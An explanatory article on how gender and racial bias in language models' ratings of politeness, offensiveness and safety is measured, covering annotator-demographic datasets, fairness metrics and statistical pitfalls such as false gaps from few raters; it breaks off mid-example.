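# Gender and racial bias in language models' social judgements, and the metrics used to detect it

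## Social judgements without a single right answer

A social-perception task is to judge how a text, face, voice or person comes across to people, for example how polite an email is, how offensive a comment is, whether a caller sounds upset or whether a politician seems trustworthy. Social psychologists have long studied such impressions, and *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) follows them in treating warmth (split into trust and sociability) and competence as the main dimensions on which people judge each other. Language models now make these judgements too, but their answers are hard to check because people disagree and often no fact settles who is right. To test whether a model serves Black people as well as White people, or women as well as men, evaluators first have to decide whose judgement it should match.

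In a real work email from the archive of Enron, the collapsed American energy company, Sheila asks Lauren to help find the right person to complete and submit some tax forms, and signs off with "Thanks." In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) showed emails like this one to American raters, people whose judgements become labels in a dataset. The raters had to imagine that the email came from a colleague and rate its politeness from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite). A rater could reasonably give Sheila's email a 2 because the request is curt, or a 4 because she says please and thank you.

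If a Reddit comment calls another user's question the dumbest of the month, some readers will find it offensive and others won't mind. Pei and Jurgens had raters score the offensiveness of real Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).

### From a prompt to a rating

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a simple prompt to get such ratings. They asked the model how "a person" would rate a text from 1 to 5, listed the five options and requested an answer without an explanation. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to 0 so that the model would return its most likely answer. This gives one whole number per text.

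Prompts can include much more than this. Ayesh and colleagues begin theirs by defining the trait in question, then tell the model to read the post as an average person would and warn it about sarcasm, because models in their pilot runs had taken ironic posts literally. Models sometimes fail to return a usable number. Tulu2-7B, a small open model, gave no valid rating for 7.5 percent of the comments in Sun and colleagues' offensiveness task when the prompt mentioned neither race nor gender.

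A single number also discards something. Before a language model writes its answer, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A researcher with access to those probabilities can read off the ones for the tokens "1" to "5" and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

q(k) = P(k) / [P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4) + P(5)]

Here P(k) is the model's probability for the token k, and q(k) is the share that goes to rating k. Suppose the shares for Sheila's email are 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.05 for ratings 1 to 5. At temperature 0 the model answers 3, which hides the 0.35 share on 4. The mean of the shares is 3.25. The shares may not match how a hundred people would vote, because a model can spread its probability for reasons unrelated to human disagreement.

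Several kinds of work rely on such ratings. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling texts for social science, where a model can cost less than hired raters, and flagging toxic posts so that human moderators have to read fewer. Developers also use models to judge other models, for example to grade a chatbot's replies for tone or harm, though Sun and colleagues urge caution about doing this on subjective questions. In each case one model may replace a panel of people, and a quirk that would average out among fifty raters then affects every label.

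### The rater and the person judged

Gender and race can affect a rating through the rater, whose view serves as the reference, or through the person judged, whose words, face, voice or conduct the model is rating.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how answers can depend on the rater. The researchers asked volunteers whether the comment "Justice for yellow man lol" was hate speech. Asian, Black and Latino participants said that it was, while the White participants' average answer was "not sure". A model that answers "not sure" matches the White participants, but this is very weak evidence of a pattern because it covers one comment and probably only a handful of people in each group. To find out whether the model consistently matches one group, researchers need many items labelled by raters whose race they know. They can then compare the model's answers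 with those of each rater group (raters who share a recorded gender, race or other attribute).

In the Enron email, the model is judging Sheila, the sender. If it gives the same request a higher politeness score when only her name is changed to Steven, the sender's gender has affected the answer. Two inputs that differ only in a cue to gender or race form a counterfactual pair. Comparing a model's answers to the pair requires no human labels.

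A model that passes one test may fail the other. It could give Sheila and Steven the same 3 but match White raters' ratings on every contested email. It could also match men's and women's ratings equally well while giving emails lower ratings when the writer is a woman.

Judging hate speech involves the group a comment attacks, as well as the rater and the comment's author, who is the person judged. The rater and the author may each belong to that group or not. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) examines combinations of the rater's attributes and those of the attacked group. This method can show, for example, whether White raters label posts aimed at Black people differently from other raters, but not how a model treats posts that Black people write.

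### Datasets that record who gave each label

Testing how the rater affects a judgement requires information about the raters, which few datasets include. Pei and Jurgens cite a review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which came with detailed information about the raters. The datasets below do include it. The last two columns give the number or share of raters, except for NLPositionality, where they count labels because Santy and colleagues break down their data that way.

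| Dataset and task | Raters per item | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN: offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments | 8.7 | 124 men, 138 women and others | 197 White, 65 non-White |
| POPQUORN: politeness of 3,718 emails | 6.7 | 236 men, 267 women and others | 367 White, 135 non-White |
| DICES-350: safety of 350 chatbot conversations | 104 | 57 women, 47 men | 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian, 13 multiracial |
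| DICES-990: safety of 990 chatbot conversations | 60–70 | 88 women, 82 men | 66 multiracial, 53 Asian, 27 White, 16 Latino, 11 Black |
| NLPositionality: acceptability of 300 actions | about 38 | 4,368 labels from women, 4,082 from men, 858 from non-binary people | 3,102 labels from White people, 1,160 Asian, 465 Black, 314 Latino |
| NLPositionality: hate speech in 300 statements | about 17 | 2,357 labels from women, 1,798 from men, 329 from non-binary people | 1,831 labels from White people, 644 Asian, 287 Black, 239 Latino |
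| Measuring Hate Speech: 39,565 social media comments | 3.5 on average, about 2 for most | 56% women, 43% men | 74% White, 9% Black, 7% Latino, 6% Asian |

Pei and Jurgens's POPQUORN dataset holds about 45,000 labels from 1,484 raters, whom the recruitment company Prolific selected to mirror the US population in sex, age and race. The total is a little misleading because the raters were spread over four tasks, two of which (answering reading questions and rewriting emails) involve no rating of this kind. The 262 people who rated offensiveness scored about 50 comments each. Brown and colleagues, whose counts of gender and race appear in the table, found that 65 of these raters were non-White, enough for only about two labels from non-White raters per comment. Sun and colleagues found labels from Black raters for 1,003 of the 1,500 comments and from Asian raters for 708. Because the sample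 mirrors the population, it includes few raters from smaller racial groups, which makes comparisons between groups harder.

For DICES-350, by contrast, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) recruited similar numbers of raters from each main racial group and had every rater judge every conversation. They excluded 19 of the 123 recruits for careless work. The conversations came from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy, and a single "yes" meant that rater's verdict was counted as unsafe. Some of those questions concern facts more than impressions, so DICES measures social perception less directly than ratings of an email's politeness do. DICES-990 drew its raters from India and the United States, which makes race hard to separate from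 country. Its counts in the table include 13 raters whose work the team later removed.

Santy and colleagues collected answers online from 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries, who took part to see how their answers compared with other people's and with an AI system's. They asked only participants in the United States about their ethnicity, so there are 287 labels from Black participants for 300 hate-speech statements, an average of less than one per statement.

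The largest collection is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, gathered 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and paid 11,143 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label them. Screening out poor work left 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments, according to Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*. The racial and gender shares in the table come from Giorgi and colleagues. The average of 3.5 raters per comment is misleading because the labels are spread unevenly. Every rater received six comments from a set of 70 reference comments, so each reference comment has more than 200 labels, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) notes, while the other comments have about two each. Since 9 percent of the raters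 are Black, 200 labels on a reference comment would include around 18 from Black raters, enough for a rough comparison by race on a single text.

Raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Kennedy and colleagues then combined the answers into one score with a Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing:

log [p(n,i,j,k) / p(n,i,j,k−1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

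The left side is the log odds that rater j answers question i about comment n with k rather than the next lower answer. On the right, θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ the question's difficulty, α the rater's threshold for seeing hate, and τ the difficulty of reaching answer k. The model estimates all four together, and θ becomes the comment's score.

For most purposes the adjustment is an improvement, since one harsh rater no longer distorts a comment's score. But it can hide differences between rater groups. If the members of a group share a lower threshold, the difference goes into α and disappears from θ. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.07 for White raters and 0.03 for non-White raters, on a scale whose standard deviation is about 2.3. Because θ describes the comment rather than the rater, these means mostly reflect which comments each group received,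 and their closeness is not evidence that the groups agree. Comparing the groups' views requires the raw answers.

### How POPQUORN's raters differed

Pei and Jurgens tested whether ratings differed with raters' backgrounds. They fitted a regression that predicts each rating from the rater's gender, race, age and education, with a separate adjustment for each item to compare people who read the same text. The coefficients are in points on the 1 to 5 scale.

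Men and women did not differ significantly in how offensive they found comments, with women's ratings averaging 0.02 points lower. This surprised the researchers because earlier work on toxic language had found a gap. Non-binary raters gave scores 0.24 points below men's. Race mattered more than being a man or a woman. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher, White raters 0.10 lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 lower. Black raters' scores were therefore almost 0.3 points above White raters'.

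On politeness, women's ratings were 0.04 points lower than men's, a statistically significant but very small difference. Black raters again gave higher scores, 0.19 points above Asian raters and 0.13 above White raters. People with a college degree rated the same emails about 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high school education, a gap more than three times as large as the one between women and men.

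Black raters thus found the comments more offensive and the emails more polite. Pei and Jurgens point to cultural differences in how people perceive politeness, but a general habit of picking higher numbers would produce the same pattern, and the regression cannot separate the two explanations. The regression also adjusts for the item but not for the individual rater, although each person gave about 50 ratings. It therefore treats fifty ratings from one unusually strict person as fifty independent pieces of evidence about that person's group, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The 0.04-point gender gap might not hold up in an analysis that also adjusted for the rater.

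These group differences are also small compared with the disagreement among individuals. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with the offensiveness scores for the same Reddit comments in an earlier dataset, Ruddit. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters' averages but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters' averages. Pei and Jurgens suggest that White people probably did most of the original labelling. They may be right, but an average over one or two people is noisier than an average over six, and noise alone lowers a correlation.

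### Majority, average or distribution

To score a model's answer, researchers need a reference rating, the human judgement that the answer should match. This is usually the majority label (the option most raters chose), the group average (the mean rating one group of raters gave the item), or the full distribution (the share of raters who chose each option).

Suppose nine people rate the imagined Reddit comment. Six White raters answer 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and three Black raters answer 3, 4 and 5, a far wider split than the real averages show. The majority label is 1, so a model that answers 1 is scored as fully correct. But that answer is 0.2 points below the White raters' average and 3 points below the Black raters' average. In the full distribution, 56 percent of the ratings are 1 and each of the other options has 11 percent, so no single answer can match it.

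The majority label is therefore riskiest for small groups, and Brown and colleagues cite earlier research showing that it can systematically underrepresent minority raters. The majority label also depends on who the raters are. In DICES-350, the crowd's majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's label for 34 percent of conversations, mostly because the expert labeled as unsafe conversations that the crowd had labeled safe.

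Sun and colleagues use group averages because they keep the groups separate, but an average of 3 can come from raters who all chose 3 or from raters split evenly between 1 and 5. A distribution shows that difference if there are enough raters. DICES-350 has enough, with 104 raters for every conversation. POPQUORN hardly has enough, and *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) used even fewer ratings per text, drawing three at random so that every text had the same number. With three ratings, each option's share can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one.

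## Measuring whether a model is less accurate for one group

Once researchers have chosen a reference rating, they can measure how far a model's answers fall from it for each group. If the average distance is larger for one group than another, the difference is called an accuracy gap. The best-known formulas for this gap come from work on lending, criminal justice and content moderation, where each case has one label that counts as true. These formulas compare groups of people being judged, such as loan applicants or the writers of comments, so researchers have had to adapt them to compare groups of raters.

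### One true label for every case

Suppose a model flags offensive comments for removal, and evaluators test it on 100 comments by women and 100 by men. Assume for now that everyone accepts the labels.

| | Comments by women | Comments by men |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, flagged | 18 | 29 |
| Offensive, missed | 2 | 11 |
| Inoffensive, flagged | 12 | 3 |
| Inoffensive, left up | 68 | 57 |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of comments. The model classifies 86 comments correctly in each group, so the accuracy difference is zero. But it flags 12 of the 80 inoffensive comments by women (a false positive rate of 15 percent) and 3 of the 60 by men (5 percent). An inoffensive comment is therefore three times as likely to be removed if a woman wrote it.

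Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that would catch this. Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the model's answer and A the group. Equalized odds holds if

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The model must flag the same share of offensive comments in both groups, and the same share of inoffensive ones. Here it does neither. Besides flagging different shares of inoffensive comments, it flags 90 percent of the offensive comments by women and 72.5 percent of those by men. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires equality only among people who deserve the good outcome, such as loan applicants who would repay. In moderation, these people are the writers of inoffensive comments, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates.

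Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, compared false positive rates for a classifier that Google used to enforce a product policy. The rate for one unnamed group of users was 5.3 times as high as for everyone else, and for another it was 2.2 times as high. They also found that a group can have more items close to the policy line, where human raters are also unsure. When they compared items with similar average human ratings, these borderline items explained only part of the gap.

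Equalizing one kind of error can unbalance another. Of the comments that the model flags, 60 percent of the women's (18 of 30) and 91 percent of the men's (29 of 32) really are offensive. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) links it to the error rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of offensive comments that the model misses, and p is the base rate, the share of comments that are offensive (20 percent for women and 40 percent for men). If the model had a PPV of 80 percent and an FNR of 20 percent for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 5 percent for women and 13 percent for men.

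Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that output a probability. Such a model is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the comments it scores at 0.7 are offensive in each group. Evaluators might also want offensive comments to get the same average score in both groups, and want the same for inoffensive comments. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

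Error rates also depend on the cutoff above which a score counts as a flag. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoided choosing a cutoff by using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Their groups are the identities that a comment mentions. They write D⁺ and D⁻ for the toxic and harmless comments in the rest of the data, and add a subscript g for those that mention the identity:

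Subgroup AUC = AUC(D⁻g + D⁺g)

BPSN AUC = AUC(D⁺ + D⁻g)

BNSP AUC = AUC(D⁻ + D⁺g)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for the reverse. Take eight comments with these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| All others | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.7 |

The subgroup AUC is 1, because among comments that mention gay people both toxic ones score higher than both harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC is only 0.5, because the toxic comment at 0.4 scores below both harmless comments about gay people. A cutoff of 0.3 would classify the other comments correctly but flag every comment that mentions gay people. A smaller shift in scores might not put any pair in the wrong order, and all three AUCs would then be 1. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues add a measure that compares the two groups' scores on toxic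 comments and, separately, on harmless ones.

All these metrics need a label that every group accepts. That is reasonable for loans, because lenders eventually learn who repaid. For toxicity, Borkan and colleagues say that they assume reliable labels and that this assumption fails in some uses. Beutel and colleagues assume that their raters are unbiased, and say that this is hard to check. Their adjustment for borderline items also depends on unbiased raters, since an item's average rating can be close to the cutoff because two groups of raters disagree about it.

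Suppose Black raters find 6 of the 12 wrongly flagged comments by women offensive, and agree with the other labels. By their labels, the false positive rate for women falls from 15 to 8 percent (6 out of 74) and the base rate rises from 20 to 26 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. A majority label would hide this difference. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) warns that models trained on majority labels can overlook minority opinions.

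### A separate reference for each rater group

Researchers who compare rater groups therefore let each group's own ratings serve as its reference. The simplest measure is the absolute error, the distance between the model's answer and the group's average rating for a text. Sun and colleagues analysed it with a mixed-effects regression, which can be written as

E(i, g) = b + β·x(g) + u(i) + e(i, g)

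E(i, g) is the error on text i for group g. To compare Black raters with White raters, x is 1 for Black raters and 0 for White raters. Then b is the typical error for White raters, β is the extra error for Black raters in points on the rating scale, and e is the part of the error that the other terms don't explain. When GPT-4 rated offensiveness, β was 0.22, so its answers were on average 0.22 points further from Black raters' averages than from White raters'.

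The term u(i) is the random effect for each comment. Some comments are hard for the model whoever rates them, so u(i) raises or lowers the expected error on each comment for both groups. This adjustment matters because Black raters scored only about two thirds of the comments. If those were the harder ones, simply comparing average errors would show a gap even if the model were equally accurate for both groups on every comment.

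Absolute error doesn't distinguish ratings that are too high from ratings that are too low. If White raters give a comment an average offensiveness rating of 2 and Black raters give it 4, a model that answers 3 has an error of 1 for both groups, although its rating is too high for White raters and too low for Black raters. A gap in absolute error can also come from an overall offset. For example, a model that rates everything too high will be further from whichever group gives lower ratings. Distinguishing an overall offset from closer agreement with one group on particular texts takes further analysis.

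Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, used correlations instead. They correlated the model's answers P with each group's averages, D₁ and D₂, and took the difference:

Δr = r(P, D₁) − r(P, D₂)

The same model answers go into both correlations, so the two rise and fall together from sample to sample, and an ordinary test for independent correlations would be wrong. Steiger's Z test allows for the overlap. With N texts, it is

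Z = (z₁ − z₂) × √(N − 3) / √(2 − 2s)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the correlations after an inverse hyperbolic tangent transformation, which makes their sampling errors roughly bell-shaped, and s measures how strongly those errors are correlated. Suppose the correlations are 0.6 and 0.5 over 200 texts. Treating them as independent (s = 0) gives Z = 1.43, which is below the usual cutoff of 1.96. If the two groups' ratings correlate at about 0.6, s is about 0.5 and Z rises to 2.02, just above the cutoff.

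Correlation doesn't change when every answer is too high or too low by the same amount. If men rate four emails 1, 2, 3 and 4 for politeness and the model answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every answer is a point too high. If women rate the same emails 2, 3, 5 and 4, the model's correlation with them is 0.8, so by this measure it is less accurate for women. But its average absolute error is 1 point for men and half a point for women, so by that measure it is less accurate for men.

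A third approach works with individual labels and needs no average. Alipour and colleagues recorded a 1 whenever the model and a rater chose the same option and a 0 otherwise, then fitted a logistic regression:

log [p / (1 − p)] = b + β·x(g) + other terms

where p is the probability that the model and the rater agree. If the model agrees with 60 percent of White raters' labels, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A β of −0.2 for Black raters multiplies the odds by 0.82, which brings agreement down to about 55 percent. The other terms can include features of the text, and Brown and colleagues found that one of these, how much the raters disagreed about it, predicted agreement better than demographics did.

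Exact agreement treats an error of one point the same as an error of four, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that it captures neither the size nor the direction of a difference. In the example of the four emails, the model agrees with women on two and with men on none, although its answers are perfectly correlated with the men's ratings. Agreement also depends on how often a group uses each point on the scale. A model that nearly always answers 1 will agree most often with the group that gives the most 1s, whether or not it can distinguish between comments.

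### Comparing whole distributions

None of these measures uses the full spread of opinion in a group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compare distributions with the Earth Mover's Distance, or EMD, the share of ratings that must be moved times the number of scale points moved. For a model's distribution p, a group's distribution q and a scale with K options,

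EMD = Σ |(p₁ + … + pₖ) − (q₁ + … + qₖ)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

This s (unrelated to the one in Steiger's test) ranges from 0, when the two distributions are at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they are identical. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment from POPQUORN that swears about new laws and tells religious politicians to stop ruling on women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and the last row shows the probabilities from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

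| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The EMD is the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals of two sets of shares. For ratings 1 to 4, the running totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1 for men and 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99 for the model. The differences are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, so the EMD is 0.97. Dividing by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives s = 0.76. The running totals for women are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75, which give an EMD of 1.45 and an s of 0.64.

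Men and women both rated this comment 2.5 on average, so the model's mean of 3.47 is equally far from both groups' means. Only a comparison of the distributions shows that the model's ratings are closer to those of the men, who chose the middle of the scale, than to those of the women, who were split.

But a model can also score well on s by spreading its probability across the options. A model that ignored the text and put 0.2 on every option would score 0.78 against the men, slightly better than Llama did, and 0.85 against the women, so it would wrongly appear to understand women better. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also report mode accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model's most likely option is also the group's most common choice. Spreading out the probabilities doesn't improve mode accuracy, but this metric has the same weakness as exact agreement, because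 it gives no credit for a near miss.

### How thin data creates a false gap

A group's average is a poor reference when few people from that group rated each text. Let μ be the average that a text would get if everyone in the group rated it. Researchers have only the average of n raters, which misses μ by a random amount. If single ratings vary around μ with variance σ², the average of n ratings has variance σ²/n, and a model that answers m has an expected squared error of

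(m − μ)² + σ²/n

The first term is the model's real error and the second is noise in the reference. Suppose σ² is 1, and six White raters and one Black rater score each text. Even a perfect model, whose answer equals μ for both groups, has an expected squared error of 0.17 for White raters and 1 for Black raters, solely because fewer Black raters were recruited.

The same thing happens with absolute error. If the noise follows a bell curve, the perfect model is off by an average of 0.33 points for White raters and 0.80 for Black raters, a false gap of almost half a point. The false gap is smaller for a model that makes large errors, because noise moves the reference towards the model's answer about as often as away from it.

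These numbers are close to the real ones for offensiveness in POPQUORN. In Sun and colleagues' data, White raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.79 across comments, compared with 1.27 for Black raters and 1.15 for Asian raters. σ² is about 1.1, according to a rough calculation from the spread of the overall averages and the low agreement among raters. At that value, averages based on one rater would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 even if all groups held the same views, so most of the extra spread could be noise. The regression's random effect can't remove this noise, because u(i) shifts both groups' errors on a text by the same amount. GPT-4's coefficient of 0.22 is smaller than the false gap in the example, so by itself it is weak evidence that the model predicts Black raters' views less accurately.

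Noise in the ratings also lowers correlations. If the true averages have a variance of 0.5 across texts and individual ratings vary around them with a variance σ² of 1, a perfect model correlates at 0.87 with averages of six raters and at 0.58 with single ratings. Exact agreement avoids this problem because it counts each label once, regardless of how many other labels there are. It still favours groups whose members agree with each other, since no single answer can match everyone when people disagree.

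Thin data causes a separate problem when researchers boil many groups down to one number, such as the difference between the best-served and worst-served group. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that such summaries are too large on average. For the variance of accuracy across K groups they derived the excess exactly:

expected variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / K

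where σ₁² to σ_K² are the sampling variances of the groups' accuracy figures. Take four groups with 1,000, 100, 50 and 25 labels and a model that is right 80 percent of the time for all of them. The true variance is zero, but the formula gives a standard deviation between groups of about 5 percentage points. Most of this comes from the smallest group. A signed difference between two groups chosen in advance doesn't have this bias, because chance pushes it up as often as down.

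### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to compare groups with equal numbers of raters. Occhipinti and colleagues randomly kept one rating per group for each text, recomputed every gap, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. They kept only one because many texts had a single Black or Asian rater. In base models, which are trained only to predict text, the gaps shrank sharply and a few changed sign, so most of the apparent bias came from unequal numbers of raters. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, the racial gaps also shrank, but every model stayed closer to White raters.

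Collecting the same number of ratings per text from each group makes the noise equal only if raters disagree with each other as much in one group as in the other. If σ² is 1 for White raters and 1.5 for Black raters, and each group supplies one rating per text, even a perfect model has a larger squared error for Black raters. Researchers also need to know how consistent each group's ratings are.

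Split-half reliability measures this consistency. Researchers randomly divide each group's raters for a text into two halves and correlate the halves' averages across texts. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full average is 2h / (1 + h). Dividing the model's correlation with the group's ratings by the square root of this reliability estimates what that correlation would be without noise. In the example above, the reliability is 0.75 with six raters and 0.33 with one. The corrected correlation is 1 for both groups, so the false gap disappears. This method can't use texts with only one rating from a group, because a single rating can't be split.

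In a related check of how well people do at the same task, Alipour and colleagues left out one rater at a time and correlated that person's labels with the average of the others. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, argue that without such a human ceiling we can't tell whether a model's score is good or poor, because individual people don't match the majority perfectly either. The ceiling can also differ between groups, so the same score may be close to the best possible for one group and well below it for another.

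One test swaps a single human rating per text for the model's and checks whether agreement among the ratings stays about the same. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by 10 percent. For offensiveness in POPQUORN, human raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, which is a disagreement of 0.71, so alpha must stay above about 0.22 when the model's ratings are included. Researchers can run the test separately within each rater group if there are at least three ratings per text from that group. DICES-350 has enough, but POPQUORN often has too few from Black and Asian raters.

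The AltRA-Test relies on a bootstrap, as do most confidence intervals in this field. A bootstrap draws a new dataset at random from the original, with some items repeated and others missing, and recomputes the result. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Drawing only texts ignores the chance variation in who rated them, so Omar and colleagues draw both texts and ratings, with the same number of ratings for every text. However, they don't use the raters' identities, so multiple ratings from the same person still count as independent evidence.

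A bootstrap doesn't correct a false gap. If a group has one rater per text in the original data, it has one in every resample, so the confidence interval surrounds the inflated gap. Lum and colleagues found that resampling also adds noise to summaries over many groups, and they subtract both this noise and the noise already in the original data. In a standard benchmark dataset on income, the usual summaries showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the differences were no longer significant after the correction.

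Researchers who test many models will find some gaps by chance. Sun and colleagues compared women with men, Black raters with White raters, and Asian raters with White raters, for nine models and two tasks. Of these 54 tests, two or three would be significant at the 5 percent level even if no gap were real. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Alipour and colleagues applied, guards against this. It ranks the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Of Sun and colleagues' nine models, only FLAN-UL2 showed a significant gender gap on offensiveness. Its p-value is about 0.016, but the smallest of nine p-values would have to be below 0.0056, so the gap would not be significant after the correction.

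Many studies drop the smallest groups. Occhipinti and colleagues removed non-binary and Hispanic raters, and *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* analyses only groups with more than 100 rated texts, a threshold that non-binary raters barely meet. Excluding small groups avoids unstable estimates, but Lum and colleagues point out that it can further marginalize the people left out. Recruiting similar numbers from each group, as DICES-350 did for race, makes excluding any of them unnecessary.

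## Telling unequal accuracy from a lean toward one group's labels

Even an accuracy gap that remains after these corrections shows only that a model's answers are further from one group's ratings than from another's. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives an example in which a model's yes-or-no labels differed from 38 percent of Black raters' labels, compared with 23 to 30 percent for raters of other ethnicities. The model may have given more yes labels than Black raters did, or fewer, or those raters may have disagreed more with each other. The gap may also be due to chance, since none of the study's 21 tests for group differences in error stayed significant after a correction for multiple testing.

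A model has label skew, a more specific fault than unequal accuracy, if it systematically tends to side with one group's labels where the groups disagree. An accuracy gap doesn't prove label skew, which can also occur without one.

### One hundred comments

Suppose two groups of raters, A and B, read the same 100 comments. Group A finds 20 of them offensive. Group B finds those 20 offensive and 20 more, so the groups disagree about 20 comments. Here is how three models would score:

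| Model | Flags among the 20 that both find offensive | Flags among the 20 that only B finds offensive | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the disputes | 20 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Flags only A's 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 80% | 60% |

The model that splits the disputes is equally accurate for both groups, but its errors are all false alarms by A's labels and all misses by B's. It removes 10 of the 80 comments that members of A consider fine and leaves up 10 of the 40 that members of B find offensive. It has no label skew, because it sides with each group equally often, but A would complain that it removes too much and B that it removes too little.

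The model that flags only A's 20 comments and the model that flags nothing both agree with A on every dispute, and both have the same 20-point accuracy gap. The first model's agreement looks like label skew, but the second agrees with A whatever the comments say, because A is the more lenient group. The gap therefore doesn't show whether a model follows A's views or rarely flags anything.

Distinguishing unequal accuracy from a lean toward one group's labels requires both comments that only group A finds offensive and comments that only group B does. Suppose that, out of 100 comments, both groups find 20 offensive, only A objects to another 10, and only B objects to another 30. A model flags the 20 shared comments, all 10 of A's and 20 of B's 30. By A's labels it makes 20 errors, all false alarms. By B's labels it also makes 20 errors, 10 false alarms and 10 misses. The model is therefore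 80 percent accurate for both groups, but it flags every comment that only A finds offensive and just two thirds of those that only B does. If the two sets of disputed comments are otherwise similar, a model that was merely strict or lenient would flag about the same share of each, so the 33-point difference is a lean toward A that does not show up in the accuracy figures.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

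With ratings instead of yes-or-no labels, algebra can separate the two explanations. For one text, let f be the model's rating, a and b the average ratings of groups A and B, d = b − a the disagreement between the groups, and m = (a + b)/2 the midpoint between them. The squared error for B minus the squared error for A is

(f − b)² − (f − a)² = (b − a)(a + b − 2f) = 2d(m − f)

If B's rating is higher and the model is below the midpoint, both d and m − f are positive, and the model is closer to A. On texts where the groups agree, d is zero and the model's errors cancel out, however large they are. Averaged over all texts, the gap is

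2 × [mean(d) × mean(m − f) + Cov(d, m − f)]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if m − f tends to be higher on texts where d is higher. The product of the two means is the offset part. It is large when the model rates everything too high or too low and one group generally gives higher ratings than the other. The covariance is the siding part, which is large when the model moves toward the same group text by text, whichever group's rating is higher.

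The two sets of four emails below, rated for politeness from 1 to 5, show each part alone.

| Email | Offset: A | Offset: B | Offset: model | Siding: A | Siding: B | Siding: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

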